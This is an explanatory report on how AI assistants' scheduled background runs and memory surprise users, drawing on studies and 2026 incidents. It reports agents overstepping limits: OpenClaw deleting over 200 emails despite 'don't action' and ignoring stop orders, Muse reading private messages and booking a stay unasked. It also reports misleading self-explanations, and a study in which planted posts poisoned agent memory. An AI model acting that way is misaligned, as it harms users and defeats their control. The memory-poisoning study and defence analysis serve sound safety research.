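In the first experiment, the agent read a misleading post during a heartbeat and then immediately got a related task from the user in the same session. When the post carried the strongest signs of credibility tested, the bold agent acted on the false claim in 61% of runs, the highest rate of the five personalities. The sceptical agent did so in 17%, and the average across all five was about 47%. Giving the agents optional web search didn't reliably prevent this. The bold agent's overall rate stayed at 61%, and its rate on financial tasks rose from 67% to 92%.

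The second experiment tested long-term memory. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and the user asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. The researchers then gave the agent the related task in a new session. A third experiment repeated this but placed the misleading post among 19 harmless ones and left on OpenClaw's usual trimming of old material. The table gives average rates, and its figures for later influence are for agents without web search.

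| What the user asked the agent to save | False claim saved: one post | Later influence: one post | False claim saved: 1 post in 20 | Later influence: 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting (a casual hint) | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned (a polite request) | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important (a direct instruction) | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
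| Useful findings from a review of the whole session, in MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 91% and 76% come from the bottom row, where the heartbeat goes straight to the misleading post, the post looks as credible as possible, and the user makes the most thorough save request. With web search, the 76% falls to 42%. In the mixed feed, which is closer to ordinary use, the same request led to later influence in 18% of runs, or 11% with web search. These rates are still uncomfortably high for a post the user never saw, and asking the assistant to save its work carefully raised them.

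The samples look small. The percentages fit 45 runs per condition (nine cases times five agents). If so, 17.8% is eight runs, and the odd dip in the mixed feed, from 17.8% to 13.3% saved, is a difference of two runs. The team tested a single model on a replica platform, with false posts that didn't adapt to the agent. The zeros in the top row show only that this version of OpenClaw saved none of the false claims when the user asked for nothing. A product that decides by itself what to save, as ChatGPT now does, could save false claims without being asked.

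### Losing track of where a memory came from

When a user asks an assistant to look something up, the answer usually comes with a link they can check. Zhang and colleagues point out that a claim from a check run in the background can be saved to memory without its source, and the assistant can later present it as something it already knew. They call this source laundering. They also argue that users are more likely to trust a claim presented this way, which is plausible, but their study had no human participants.

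The gym note has the same problem without any false information. "Wants to cancel gym membership" could come from the user's own remark, from an email in which their partner complained about the cost, or from the model's guess after seeing that the user hadn't been since January. The note would read the same in each case, but the user would want the assistant to treat the three cases very differently.

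OpenClaw has since gone further than the February proposal to remove quiet heartbeat turns from the transcript. According to OpenClaw, the current version labels the origin of each piece of indexed memory as the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. Program code stores the label separately, so the model can't change it by writing a note. The nightly job ignores anything untrusted and anything from heartbeat or scheduled sessions. After the model reads a web page, anything it writes before the user's next message counts as untrusted.

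These rules should close the route from a background check to MEMORY.md through the nightly job. They leave several others open:

- A run with access to the files can edit MEMORY.md directly, as OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges.
- Only tools that declare their results as coming from the network cause the untrusted label. Text from a file on the user's own computer doesn't, even if the user downloaded it from a stranger.
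- OpenClaw excludes background sessions by type, but scheduled turns can also run inside an existing conversation. A reviewer should test which type OpenClaw assigns to these.
- The labels control long-term memory. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment the false claim never needed to get that far.

The records also have gaps. Handwritten notes, the agent's direct edits and older entries may have no source conversation on record, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*. OpenClaw keeps one trust record each for MEMORY.md and USER.md, covering only the latest write it tracked to that file.

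This protection against bad memories can also block good ones. If the assistant reads a web page and then edits MEMORY.md with one of the tracked tools, OpenClaw marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. The user's own entries no longer load either, including "ask me first" if they had saved it there. OpenClaw records this in a log and in the output of a diagnostic command, `openclaw doctor`, but few users will look at either.

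Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of the remedies they suggest, and their percentages don't apply to the current version of OpenClaw. The project doesn't claim that its labels stop every attack of this kind.

### Why a schedule and memory together surprise more

A scheduled run that doesn't use memory is fairly predictable. The briefing changes with the inbox, but the user knows roughly what a summary of the night's email looks like. When an assistant with memory has no schedule, it can bring up an old remark only in reply to a message the user has just sent. The user knows what they asked and can ask right away why the remark came up.

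When a product has both scheduled runs and memory, a briefing can bring up an old remark when the user isn't thinking about it, in a message they didn't just ask for. They may have set up the briefing months before or after making the remark, with no reason at either point to connect the two.

The screens don't help much. The task page shows a briefing at 7:00 but doesn't mention a gym. The memory page shows that the user wants to cancel their gym membership, with no sign that a task will use this. Each page looks harmless and is accurate but incomplete, so a user could check both carefully and still be surprised the next morning.

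A match between a saved note and something new in the inbox may be very unlikely in any one run but quite likely over a year, because a daily briefing gives each note 365 chances to match and a half-hourly check gives it 17,520. A briefing's content can also change while its schedule stays the same. If consolidation rewrites a note at 3:00, the 7:00 briefing may differ from yesterday's even though the user has changed nothing and the inbox is much the same.

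Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not measure the combined effect. All their agents read the false posts during a heartbeat, and no comparison group read the same posts at a user's request. The results show that background reading can affect later advice, but not how much of the effect comes from the reading being done in the background.

### Following the gym remark into the briefing

Suppose the user's assistant has memory like OpenClaw's, and a reviewer has access to all its records. The history of the paragraph might look like this:

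| When | What happened | Who wrote it | Where it went | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | In a chat about household spending, the user typed "I should probably cancel the gym" | The user | The chat transcript | Their own message |
| 12 March, later | The chat grew long, and before compaction the model saved "Wants to cancel gym membership" | The model, unasked | The daily note | Nothing |
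| April to June | The user asked about money several times, and searches of memory turned up the note | OpenClaw's program code | A record of which notes searches find | Perhaps a mention in a reply |
| 20 June, 3:00 | The nightly job promoted the note | A background process | MEMORY.md | Nothing, unless they opened DREAMS.md |
| 9 September, 7:00 | The briefing run loaded MEMORY.md, opened the gym's new invoice and connected the two | A background run | The briefing, and a new note that the fee had gone up | The paragraph about the gym |

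The meaning changed on 12 March, when "I should probably" became "wants to". Everything after that is reasonable if the note is right, since someone who wants to leave a gym would probably like to know that it has raised its price. But the user had only been thinking aloud, and by September nothing in the note showed that.

To confirm the history, the reviewer repeats the 7:00 run on a copy of the account. If the note is removed, the briefing might list the invoice among the other bills or leave it out. If the invoice is removed, the briefing probably won't mention the gym at all. If both results hold over several repeats, the paragraph depended on both the note and the invoice. The reviewer can then rule out the user's theory that the gym had sent a promotional email.

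The new note about the fee also needs watching. If the assistant saves a note each time it mentions the gym, there could be five by Friday, and a consolidation process that gives more weight to repeated topics might treat them as evidence of a strong interest. OpenClaw guards against this by marking material that came from memory so that the program doesn't save it again as new. If a product's maker describes no such protection, the reviewer can run the briefing for a week and count the notes that mention the gym.

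## Cases in which the assistant surprised its user

The gym example is fictional, so its history could be complete. Real users who report a surprise can usually describe what they had asked for and what the assistant did, but they rarely know what started the run or what the assistant's memory added to it. Most of the gaps in the cases below, all from 2026, concern those two things. Some of the best-known cases did not involve background runs.

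### Muse's messages to Meta's own staff

The largest collection of cases is in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, an investigation from 18 November that draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees.

One employee had Muse on her personal phone. It reminded her, unasked, to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked to. She learned from the reminder that Muse could see the message, and nobody knows how long it had been able to.

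A colleague replied that he had found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. A Meta spokesperson disputed this, saying that Android users must opt in to notification access (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*).

Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. Muse read them through notifications on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone, and Apple has since largely blocked this access on Macs. Because the testers asked Muse for the messages, their results show that it could access them but don't explain why it brought one up unasked.

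*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in early November a member of Meta's Muse team told colleagues that built-in prompts push the agent to engage users between sessions. He was explaining a different group of messages, which he thought Muse had made up, but the same prompts may well have started the run that produced the Signal reminder.

It is also unknown what Muse's memory contributed. According to Infobae, Wired found that Muse automatically builds a page on each person in the user's life, including relatives, so it may have had a note about the sister. But the notification alone could have been enough.

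One of the messages he was explaining went to an employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides. In November, Muse added the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account to one of these chats. The employee saw the balances as soon as they arrived. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that they belonged to somebody else.

Meta says that the model invented, or "hallucinated", many such messages and that the company has dealt with them. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they were invented or contained other people's data. In late September, a member of the Muse team described a similar problem as a glitch that was resolved the same day. The internal posts record such incidents from mid-September into November.

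Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports a similar scare involving Instinct, a rival assistant. A user posted screenshots that appeared to show Instinct describing another person's financial document. Instinct's founder called the response a hallucination but didn't explain how he knew.

Reuters also cites an employee who said Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It isn't clear what the employee had asked for, so the booking could have come from a background run or from a request for help with a holiday. Meta says that Muse asks before making purchases and that staff use different versions from the public, so either the safeguard failed or the employee's version worked differently.

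### A column idea from private messages

Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist who complained about Muse, installed it on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. The Tom's Hardware article *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he gave Muse some simple tasks and that it offered to help him find article ideas.

In September, the columnist Aten was texting his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Muse sent him a notification "moments later", according to his column, which is quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. The notification suggested that the conversation would make a good column. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages.

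Aten learned of the suggestion at once but had to investigate to learn the rest. When he asked, Muse answered that it had seen notifications on his Mac and had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that a feature for syncing messages to Meta's servers was turned on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database. Muse had been publicly available for about three weeks at most, so this could not have gone on longer than that unless he had an earlier version.

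Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to reproduce the access on his own Mac. The operating system blocked his program from the database because he hadn't granted it the Full Disk Access permission. When he tried going through another program that had this permission, a prompt appeared that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

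Reece is fairly confident that Muse can't read the database without permission. Aten says he never gave it Full Disk Access, and Reece's test doesn't explain the row count. Muse could also have seen the conversation through the accessibility and screenshot tools, as in Reuters' later test. But this wouldn't obviously explain the row count either.

It is unclear what started the run or what role memory played. An incoming message may have triggered it, and Muse may have saved a note that Aten wanted article ideas. If so, he had asked for the ideas but hadn't expected Muse to look for them in his private conversations.

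Infobae also mentions a YouTuber who said Muse had offered his home address to a stranger through Facebook's Marketplace. The account is second-hand, and Infobae does not name him or report how Muse was set up, what triggered the offer, what memory contributed or when he found out. In another case, Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage, told Mint that Muse had helped sell his bed and mattress by dealing with a Marketplace buyer without involving him. A buyer who collects a mattress needs an address, so giving one out could be part of the job or a serious breach, depending on how Muse was set up.

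### A dating profile from a broad instruction

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do. According to an AFP report in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as well as other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and started screening potential dates. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

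AFP doesn't report whether the agent did this straight after his instruction or during a later run. If OpenClaw's heartbeat was on, the agent ran every half hour and could have returned to the idea without a new instruction. AFP also doesn't report how Luo found out or how long it took, only that the screening had already begun by then.

The profile described Luo as somebody who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. The agent may have drawn this from its memory of earlier chats or made it up.

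### Two foreground tasks that went wrong

In the best-known case of the year, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She asked it to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, Yue attributed this to compaction. She said her large inbox had triggered it and that it had dropped her instruction. This is her own diagnosis, though it fits how OpenClaw shortens long sessions.

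The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained the executive's trust. But if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial couldn't have shown her what would happen on the larger one.

Yue knew what she had asked the agent to do, and she noticed the deletions while they were happening. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it by instant message to stop. The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

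In the other case, Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, an assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. Mint reports that he ended up with bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund, and that a delivery worker told him the AI was calling every minute. Sanjeed had to escalate the matter to stop the calls. It isn't known how long the calls had gone on before the worker told him, or whether memory played a part. Mint also notes that replies from such services can come from software, human staff or both.

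Both runs count as foreground because they started with something the user had just asked for. A user may still not know everything the assistant is doing in a foreground run. Sanjeed knew that Faff was arranging a courier, but not that it was phoning one over and over.

### Tasks that stopped silently

An assistant can also surprise its user by doing nothing. Katie Paul, reporting for Reuters on the day Muse launched, describes an internal post by a Meta employee who had asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped reloading the page after about 15 minutes, didn't report other errors, and sometimes switched the monitoring off without explanation. Paul's account of the post doesn't include how the employee noticed or how long that took, and nothing in it suggests that memory was involved. Even an hour's delay in noticing could mean missing a ticket sale.

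A similar complaint about ChatGPT comes from a single user. In *When questioned, ChatGPT explicitly acknowledged that it could not determine why*, Hetzscholdt (2026) describes a recurring task that last ran on 16 October. The next day he asked ChatGPT to find the task, which turned out to be disabled. ChatGPT switched it back on but couldn't determine who or what had disabled it, or when. ChatGPT also wrote the post, so the possible causes it lists, such as a software bug or an accidental click, are a model's guesses.

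OpenAI automatically pauses tasks in some situations, such as when a user archives the chat, so this may have been an ordinary pause. It is unknown whether memory contributed. Hetzscholdt found the problem within about a day of the last successful run. A user whose task normally sends a message only once or twice a year could take months to notice.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by how the run started, by the kind of surprise (unauthorised actions, forgotten permissions, or bad timing or form), and by which of the four awareness questions the user couldn't answer. Where the facts are disputed, it gives both possibilities.

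| Case | Type of run | Kind of surprise | Question that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reminder (Muse) | Background | Unauthorised, or a forgotten permission | What has it done? What caused it? |
| Bank balances (Muse) | Probably background | None of the three if the balances were invented | What has it done? What caused it? |
| Airbnb booking (Muse) | Unknown | Unauthorised | Unknown |
| Column idea (Muse) | Background | Unauthorised, or a forgotten permission | What has it done? What caused it? |
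| Home address (Muse) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dating profile (OpenClaw) | Unknown | Unauthorised, despite a broad instruction | What has it done? |
| Deleted emails (OpenClaw) | Foreground | Unauthorised | How do I stop it? |
| Courier calls (Faff) | Foreground | Timing or form | What has it done? How do I stop it? |
| Ticket watch (Muse) | Background | None of the three: work stopped | What has it done? What caused it? |
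| Disabled task (ChatGPT) | Background | None of the three: work stopped | What has it done? What caused it? |

Luo's case is the hardest to classify. He remembered his instruction but hadn't thought it covered a dating site, so the test given earlier would make this a problem of timing or form. That seems too lenient for a public profile that represents him to strangers. An instruction to join "other platforms" is about as vague as a general goal, so the agent should have asked first.

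The three kinds all involve something the assistant really did, so they don't cover the bank balances if Muse invented them. In that case, no bank data was involved, and tighter permissions wouldn't have prevented the message. The user needs a record of which accounts the run opened to tell a false message from a leak.

The cause remained unknown in all five cases that were, or probably were, background runs. Several users asked the assistant. Muse gave Aten an explanation that he and Reece rejected, and ChatGPT couldn't account for the disabled task. When another Meta employee asked Muse about a stray message on parental control of a child's data, it said it had no good explanation and suggested ignoring the message. The only useful clue to a trigger came from a member of the team that builds Muse, who pointed to the prompts between sessions.

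In none of these cases had the user clearly forgotten giving permission, though in two they may have. Forgetting may be more common than these cases suggest, because someone who complains about a cancelled subscription and then finds their own instruction from March has little reason to tell a reporter.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Reuters' two dozen posts do not show that such incidents are rare, even though Muse has been downloaded 10 million times. The posts came only from Meta employees, many of them through a group set up for reporting problems, which most users don't have. Reuters also may not have seen all of the employees' posts.

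Public registers of AI incidents don't solve this, because they tend to record what the press covers. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It attributes to OpenClaw a fake profile made with a real person's photos. AFP had traced such photos to June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no AI agent. It also quoted a professor who thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account in Chong's likeness. Counting such entries would measure press coverage and repeat any errors in the summaries.

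Users also complain only about surprises they notice and dislike. Saumya Saxena, who works at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told Mint that Instinct had found a tax notice in his email, asked for his credentials and dealt with it. He was pleased and said he would have paid an accountant for the work, but another user might have been alarmed by the same initiative.

The people in these cases aren't typical users either. Yue, Luo and Sanjeed work with AI, Aten reviews technology, and the Muse posts came from staff of the company that makes Muse. They may run into more trouble than most because they try new agents early and give them more to do. They are also better at investigating. Few people would think to check how many rows of a message database their assistant had copied, so the same thing could happen to other users without their knowing.

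## What studies show users know

To find out how many users don't know what their assistant does in the background, a study could ask a sample of users what happens while they are away and compare their answers with the assistant's records. Incident reports can't show this, and most research so far measures only something close to it. Researchers have counted saved memories, interviewed people about chatbots, watched volunteers work with an agent, and read what OpenClaw's users post on Reddit. Each method captures part of awareness, and the results are easy to overinterpret.

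### Memories that nobody asked for

The best numbers are about who decides what goes into memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only regular users with at least 100 conversations. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

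To find out whether users had asked for each save, the researchers searched their messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a message. ChatGPT had saved the rest without a detectable request. The search found requests from only 25 of the 65 people, so ChatGPT had apparently saved every entry for the other 40 without being asked.

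A word search might wrongly count a message that mentions a grocery store, and it misses requests that users put in other words. The phrases listed in the paper are all English, but most of the participants lived in continental Europe and may have chatted in other languages. Still, the search would have had to miss hundreds of requests to change the overall result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same split for 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates, of which 4.64% came from a direct command.

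Neither result shows that users were unaware, since someone can know that ChatGPT saves things and never ask it to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* presents its 96% figure as a striking contrast with OpenAI's FAQ, where the company told users they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers. However, OpenAI also wrote in its documentation, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, that ChatGPT may save details "without you needing to ask". A user who had read that sentence would not have been surprised by the figure, but the donated data can't show how many users had read it.

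ChatGPT made all these saves in foreground runs. Users have even less chance of noticing the background rewrites it has done since June 2026.

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the entries were true to what people had written. They gave a language model each entry together with the user's history and asked it to rate the support:

| Support in the user's own history | Share of entries |
|---|---|
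| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some of the low ratings were unfair because the rating model didn't see a file the user had uploaded. Others were deserved because the note went beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved a note that they like Nirvana. Turning "I should probably cancel the gym" into "wants to cancel" is the same small step. Most entries were accurate, so users who open the list will mostly recognise themselves in it, which may make the occasional wrong note harder to spot.

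### What people believe about memory

Interviews can measure awareness more directly because they ask people what they think is going on. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about chatbot memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. This is a different group from the researchers who tested OpenClaw's heartbeat. They sorted the answers into four beliefs. The interviews weren't about assistants with scheduled runs, so the last column of the table below is an inference about what each belief would mean for one.

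| Belief | In a participant's words | Likely mistake about a background run |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts only as long as the chat | It "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues" | Closing the chat keeps a remark out of tomorrow's briefing |
| Chats become part of the model's training data | "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" | There is no single note that the user could delete |
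| The model picks out important points and stores them | It will "extract what points it needs to remember" | The model only does this during a chat |
| No clear idea | "I don't know how it works" | No way to guess why an old remark came up |

The third belief is fairly close to how ChatGPT's memory works, and the people who held it often had some technical background. But not everyone with technical knowledge held it. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the memory function, and another wasn't sure it existed.

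People acted on these beliefs. Some who thought that memory ended with the chat opened a new one to reset the model when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This works in a product without persistent memory, and they seem to have learned to expect it, but it stops working once a product remembers across chats. The user with the gym paragraph could likewise start a new chat and wrongly assume that the old remark is gone.

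All 18 participants were between 19 and 27, most were students or graduates, and the interviews took place in 2025 or earlier. The interviews show that these beliefs exist among young, educated users who try several chatbots, but the sample is too small to show how common each belief is. The participants may also have been right about some of the other chatbots they used.

Users of AI companions (chatbots that play a friend, partner or character) interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) knew that the companion remembered things, but complained about when it brought them up. One recalled a role-play in which the companion dropped a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder it had stored in memory. Another, who used Doubao and DeepSeek, reported unwelcome uses of memory "every three or four days". That is one person's estimate, and the paper warns against using its themes to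 judge how common anything is.

These companion users could at least see the memory taking effect, because it interrupted their conversations. Users have no such chance to notice when a note makes a scheduled run open one email and skip another.

### Surprised in front of the screen

If people overlook what an agent does while they are watching it, they will probably overlook more when they are away. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech who had never used OpenClaw do five tasks with it: find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check an assignment before submission. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. A terminal window next to the chat showed OpenClaw's file operations.

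In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file as well as giving it in the chat. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them, and one complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" the extra file. Several also noted with concern that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline, though neither action caused any harm.

Eight of the 20 students reported surprise. Because the sample is small, this is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 19% to 64% among similar students. The count also depends on what students chose to write down. Some may have been surprised without mentioning it, and others may never have noticed the file.

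The students reacted much more strongly to the email task. They asked OpenClaw to draft and send a message, and it did so without showing them the text first. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, against 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. All 20 also named the missing confirmation as a concern, but the ratings are better evidence because the form asked everyone to name the most confusing or risky part of the task.

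One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send an email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. People can therefore expect a pause they didn't ask for. Pochampally and colleagues call the resulting discomfort "delegation regret": the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked before doing it. With a scheduled task, a user could write "send" in March and still expect a review in September, when nobody is there to notice that the agent didn't stop for one.

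Of the 64 students who filled in the screening survey, most of them computer science majors, 11% couldn't say whether they had ever used an AI tool that takes actions across files, websites and other environments. A question such as "Does your assistant act on its own?" may therefore get unreliable answers even from people who work with these tools.

Users had similar trouble with two earlier commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to think aloud while using them for simple tasks. Participants mostly completed the tasks and were generally impressed, but they struggled, partly because the agents' abilities didn't match what they had imagined. They also found that the agents assumed their trust without earning it and sent them an overwhelming amount of communication.

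Users usually notice a mismatch of this kind quickly in a foreground task, because they see the agent fail or do something odd, but in a background run it can last for months. Since users also complained about too much communication, we should not assume that an assistant that reports everything keeps its users well informed. However, Shome and colleagues studied usability and did not set out to measure what people know about background runs.

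### Assistants that make the first move

A few research teams have studied people using an agent that acts without being asked. The longest of these studies, *"Having Lunch Now"* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026), is also the most like a morning briefing. It gave 12 graduate students a productivity coach called PITCH for 14 days. PITCH started a conversation every morning to ask about the day's plans and another every evening to ask how they had gone, for a total of 336 conversations.

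PITCH asked scheduled questions in the morning and based its evening questions on the answers. If a student had planned to write part of a literature review, PITCH asked in the evening whether they had finished it. Participants accepted some of its suggestions, negotiated over others, and sometimes resisted or stopped engaging. The researchers criticise PITCH for being rigid, moving on too early and promising too much.

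The students had little reason to wonder why PITCH brought something up, because they had mentioned it that morning when PITCH asked about their plans, and they knew it would be back in the evening. The gym remark was six months old when it appeared in the briefing, and the user had made it in a chat about something else. Fewer users can probably follow the route from remark to message as it gets longer and less obvious. Abbas and colleagues can't confirm this, because they studied how people talked with PITCH and not what they knew about it. All of PITCH's scheduled work also ended in a visible question, so there were no silent runs that users could have missed.

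Dawn, a research agent from Stanford, did more out of sight. In *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred their motives and proposed things it could do for them. In 140 ratings on 35 tasks, participants judged that proposals based on inferred motives met their underlying needs better and were no less useful in the short term.

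This is good news for makers of proactive assistants, but people may well appreciate a suggestion without knowing which week of their behaviour it came from. The ratings don't show whether participants could have named the observations behind a proposal, or whether they would have expected Dawn to draw such conclusions about them.

A study of an "always-on" assistant may not cover background runs either. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to smart glasses with a camera that streams continuously. They compared this system with two simpler set-ups in a laboratory test with 12 people, and four of the researchers also wore it in daily life. The camera was always on, but the agent worked when somebody asked it to, and all 555 interactions in the daily-life part began with the wearer speaking. The researchers measured speed, difficulty and workload.

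### Finding out from the bill

OpenClaw's users have discussed its background runs on Reddit since early 2026. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April. They used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts and code each for what the writer cared about, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the agent had met the writer's wishes. This left 73,093 posts.

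About 13% of these posts were mainly about what the agent consumed and what it cost. Only about 3%, calculated from the proportions in the paper, were mainly about logs, traces and other ways of seeing what the agent had done. Costs also disappointed people more often than any other part of the agent. OpenClaw had met the writer's wishes in 35% of posts about costs and 56% of posts about seeing what it had done.

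One reason may be that users can learn from a bill about work they hadn't known was happening. One user found that they had been paying for "48 heartbeats a day to silently check if anything was scheduled", which matches OpenClaw's default interval. These checks found nothing, and the user paid for them at the rates of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Another user complained that a message containing only the word "test" could use more than 100,000 tokens. Ma and colleagues conclude that people objected less to high prices than to consumption that happened without their knowledge.

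That conclusion is based on much less material than readers might assume from the headline number. One researcher read 240 excerpts to interpret the statistics, including 40 from posts about affordability. These show that some people learned about background runs through their spending, but there are too few to estimate how many. The statistics also count posts rather than people, so one annoyed user can be counted many times.

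Still, the Reddit posts suggest that background activity may be harder to notice in newer products. Many of these OpenClaw users paid by usage, so their bills incidentally showed the cost of silent checks. Muse is free for most uses, and a flat subscription costs the same whether the assistant checks the inbox once a day or every hour.

Some of users' beliefs in early 2026 may also have been accurate at the time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when researchers ran OpenClaw agents that February, scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. The researchers often had to restart a job or tell the agent to check its email. A new version, installed on 10 February, fixed part of the problem. Until then, a user who had concluded from experience that OpenClaw did little unless prompted would have been roughly right.

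### Understanding the timer without predicting the action

People who understand how their assistant works do not always know what it will do. The best evidence for this comes from people who built the background features themselves. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified an AI companion, adding features such as external memory, timers that wake the model, and access to tools. Six of them had never programmed before.

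One participant, P10, mentioned in passing to her companion that she regretted not attending a particular school, but didn't ask it to do anything about it. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website. She found this moving. When the interviewers asked whether knowing about the preset routine changed her feelings, she said it didn't, because "waking him up was programmed" but what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

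P10's companion behaved much like the assistant that brought up the gym. A timer triggered the model, which had access to an old remark and used it in a way nobody had requested. P10 knew about the timer because she had set it up, and she recognised the remark. She could have predicted when the companion would run and which tools it could use, but not that it would look up the school that day.

Her explanation is reasonable. The code started the run and left the model to choose the activity, so the choice was not hers. Saying that the companion "decided" is a practical way to describe this and doesn't require believing that the companion is conscious. Another participant, P1, said outright that AI has no consciousness, even though her companion felt more and more like a conscious being.

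When an action is unwelcome, however, a user who attributes it to the assistant's own wishes has less reason to look for a cause they can change. The model's choices depend on the prompt it receives on waking, the notes in its memory and the tools it can reach, and a user can change all three, for example by deleting a note. Feng and colleagues also warn that people may come to see the joint result of a developer's defaults, a user's settings and a model's output as the agent's own decision, which affects whom they hold responsible.

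Building the system didn't always help people find the cause of a problem, either. P7, whose companion kept choosing the wrong tools, considered several explanations and tried a different prompt and fewer tools, but never found out which explanation was right. P2 suspected that a change to the underlying model had altered her companion's personality but couldn't be sure. Like the Reddit user with the 48 heartbeats, P1 found out what her agent had done from its consequences. The agent had modified files on her computer, which disrupted its messaging connection, and she then restricted it to read-only access.

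Awareness, as the four questions define it, doesn't require users to predict an assistant's next action. P10's case shows that a good understanding of the mechanism helps little with such predictions. It also shows why an explanation of the mechanism can't replace a record. A user who knows that the assistant wakes every 30 minutes still has to look somewhere to find out what it did at 2:30.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 recruited on one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Someone who wants a partner with an independent personality has a reason to welcome a choice she didn't program, but a person who uses an assistant to sort receipts may be more inclined to call the same behaviour a bug. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts and did not verify how the participants'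 systems worked.

However, these participants probably knew far more about their timers than most people who install a finished product. The gap between understanding the mechanism and predicting the action would exist for ordinary users too, because it comes from how the software works. It is unclear whether they would also think the assistant had made a decision.

Some participants chose not to know certain things. P10 went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She knew the letters were going out, but a study that only counted how often people open a log would group her with users who don't know their assistant sends email.

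### Older lessons from cockpits, smart speakers and phones

Automation surprised people long before language models. Pochampally and colleagues compare their students' reactions with the findings of Sarter and Woods, who documented how cockpit automation confused flight crews when it did something correct but unexpected. Even pilots, who have extensive training and sit in front of the instruments, can lose track of what a machine is doing, so it is hard to blame the user of a free app for the same thing.

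Training, the remedy from aviation, only partly works for AI assistants. Cockpit automation follows rules, however complicated, so a pilot who learns that a certain mode makes the aircraft climb can expect it to do so next time. An assistant may respond to the same email differently on two mornings. Training can teach users what starts the assistant and what its limits are, but not a fixed list of actions to expect.

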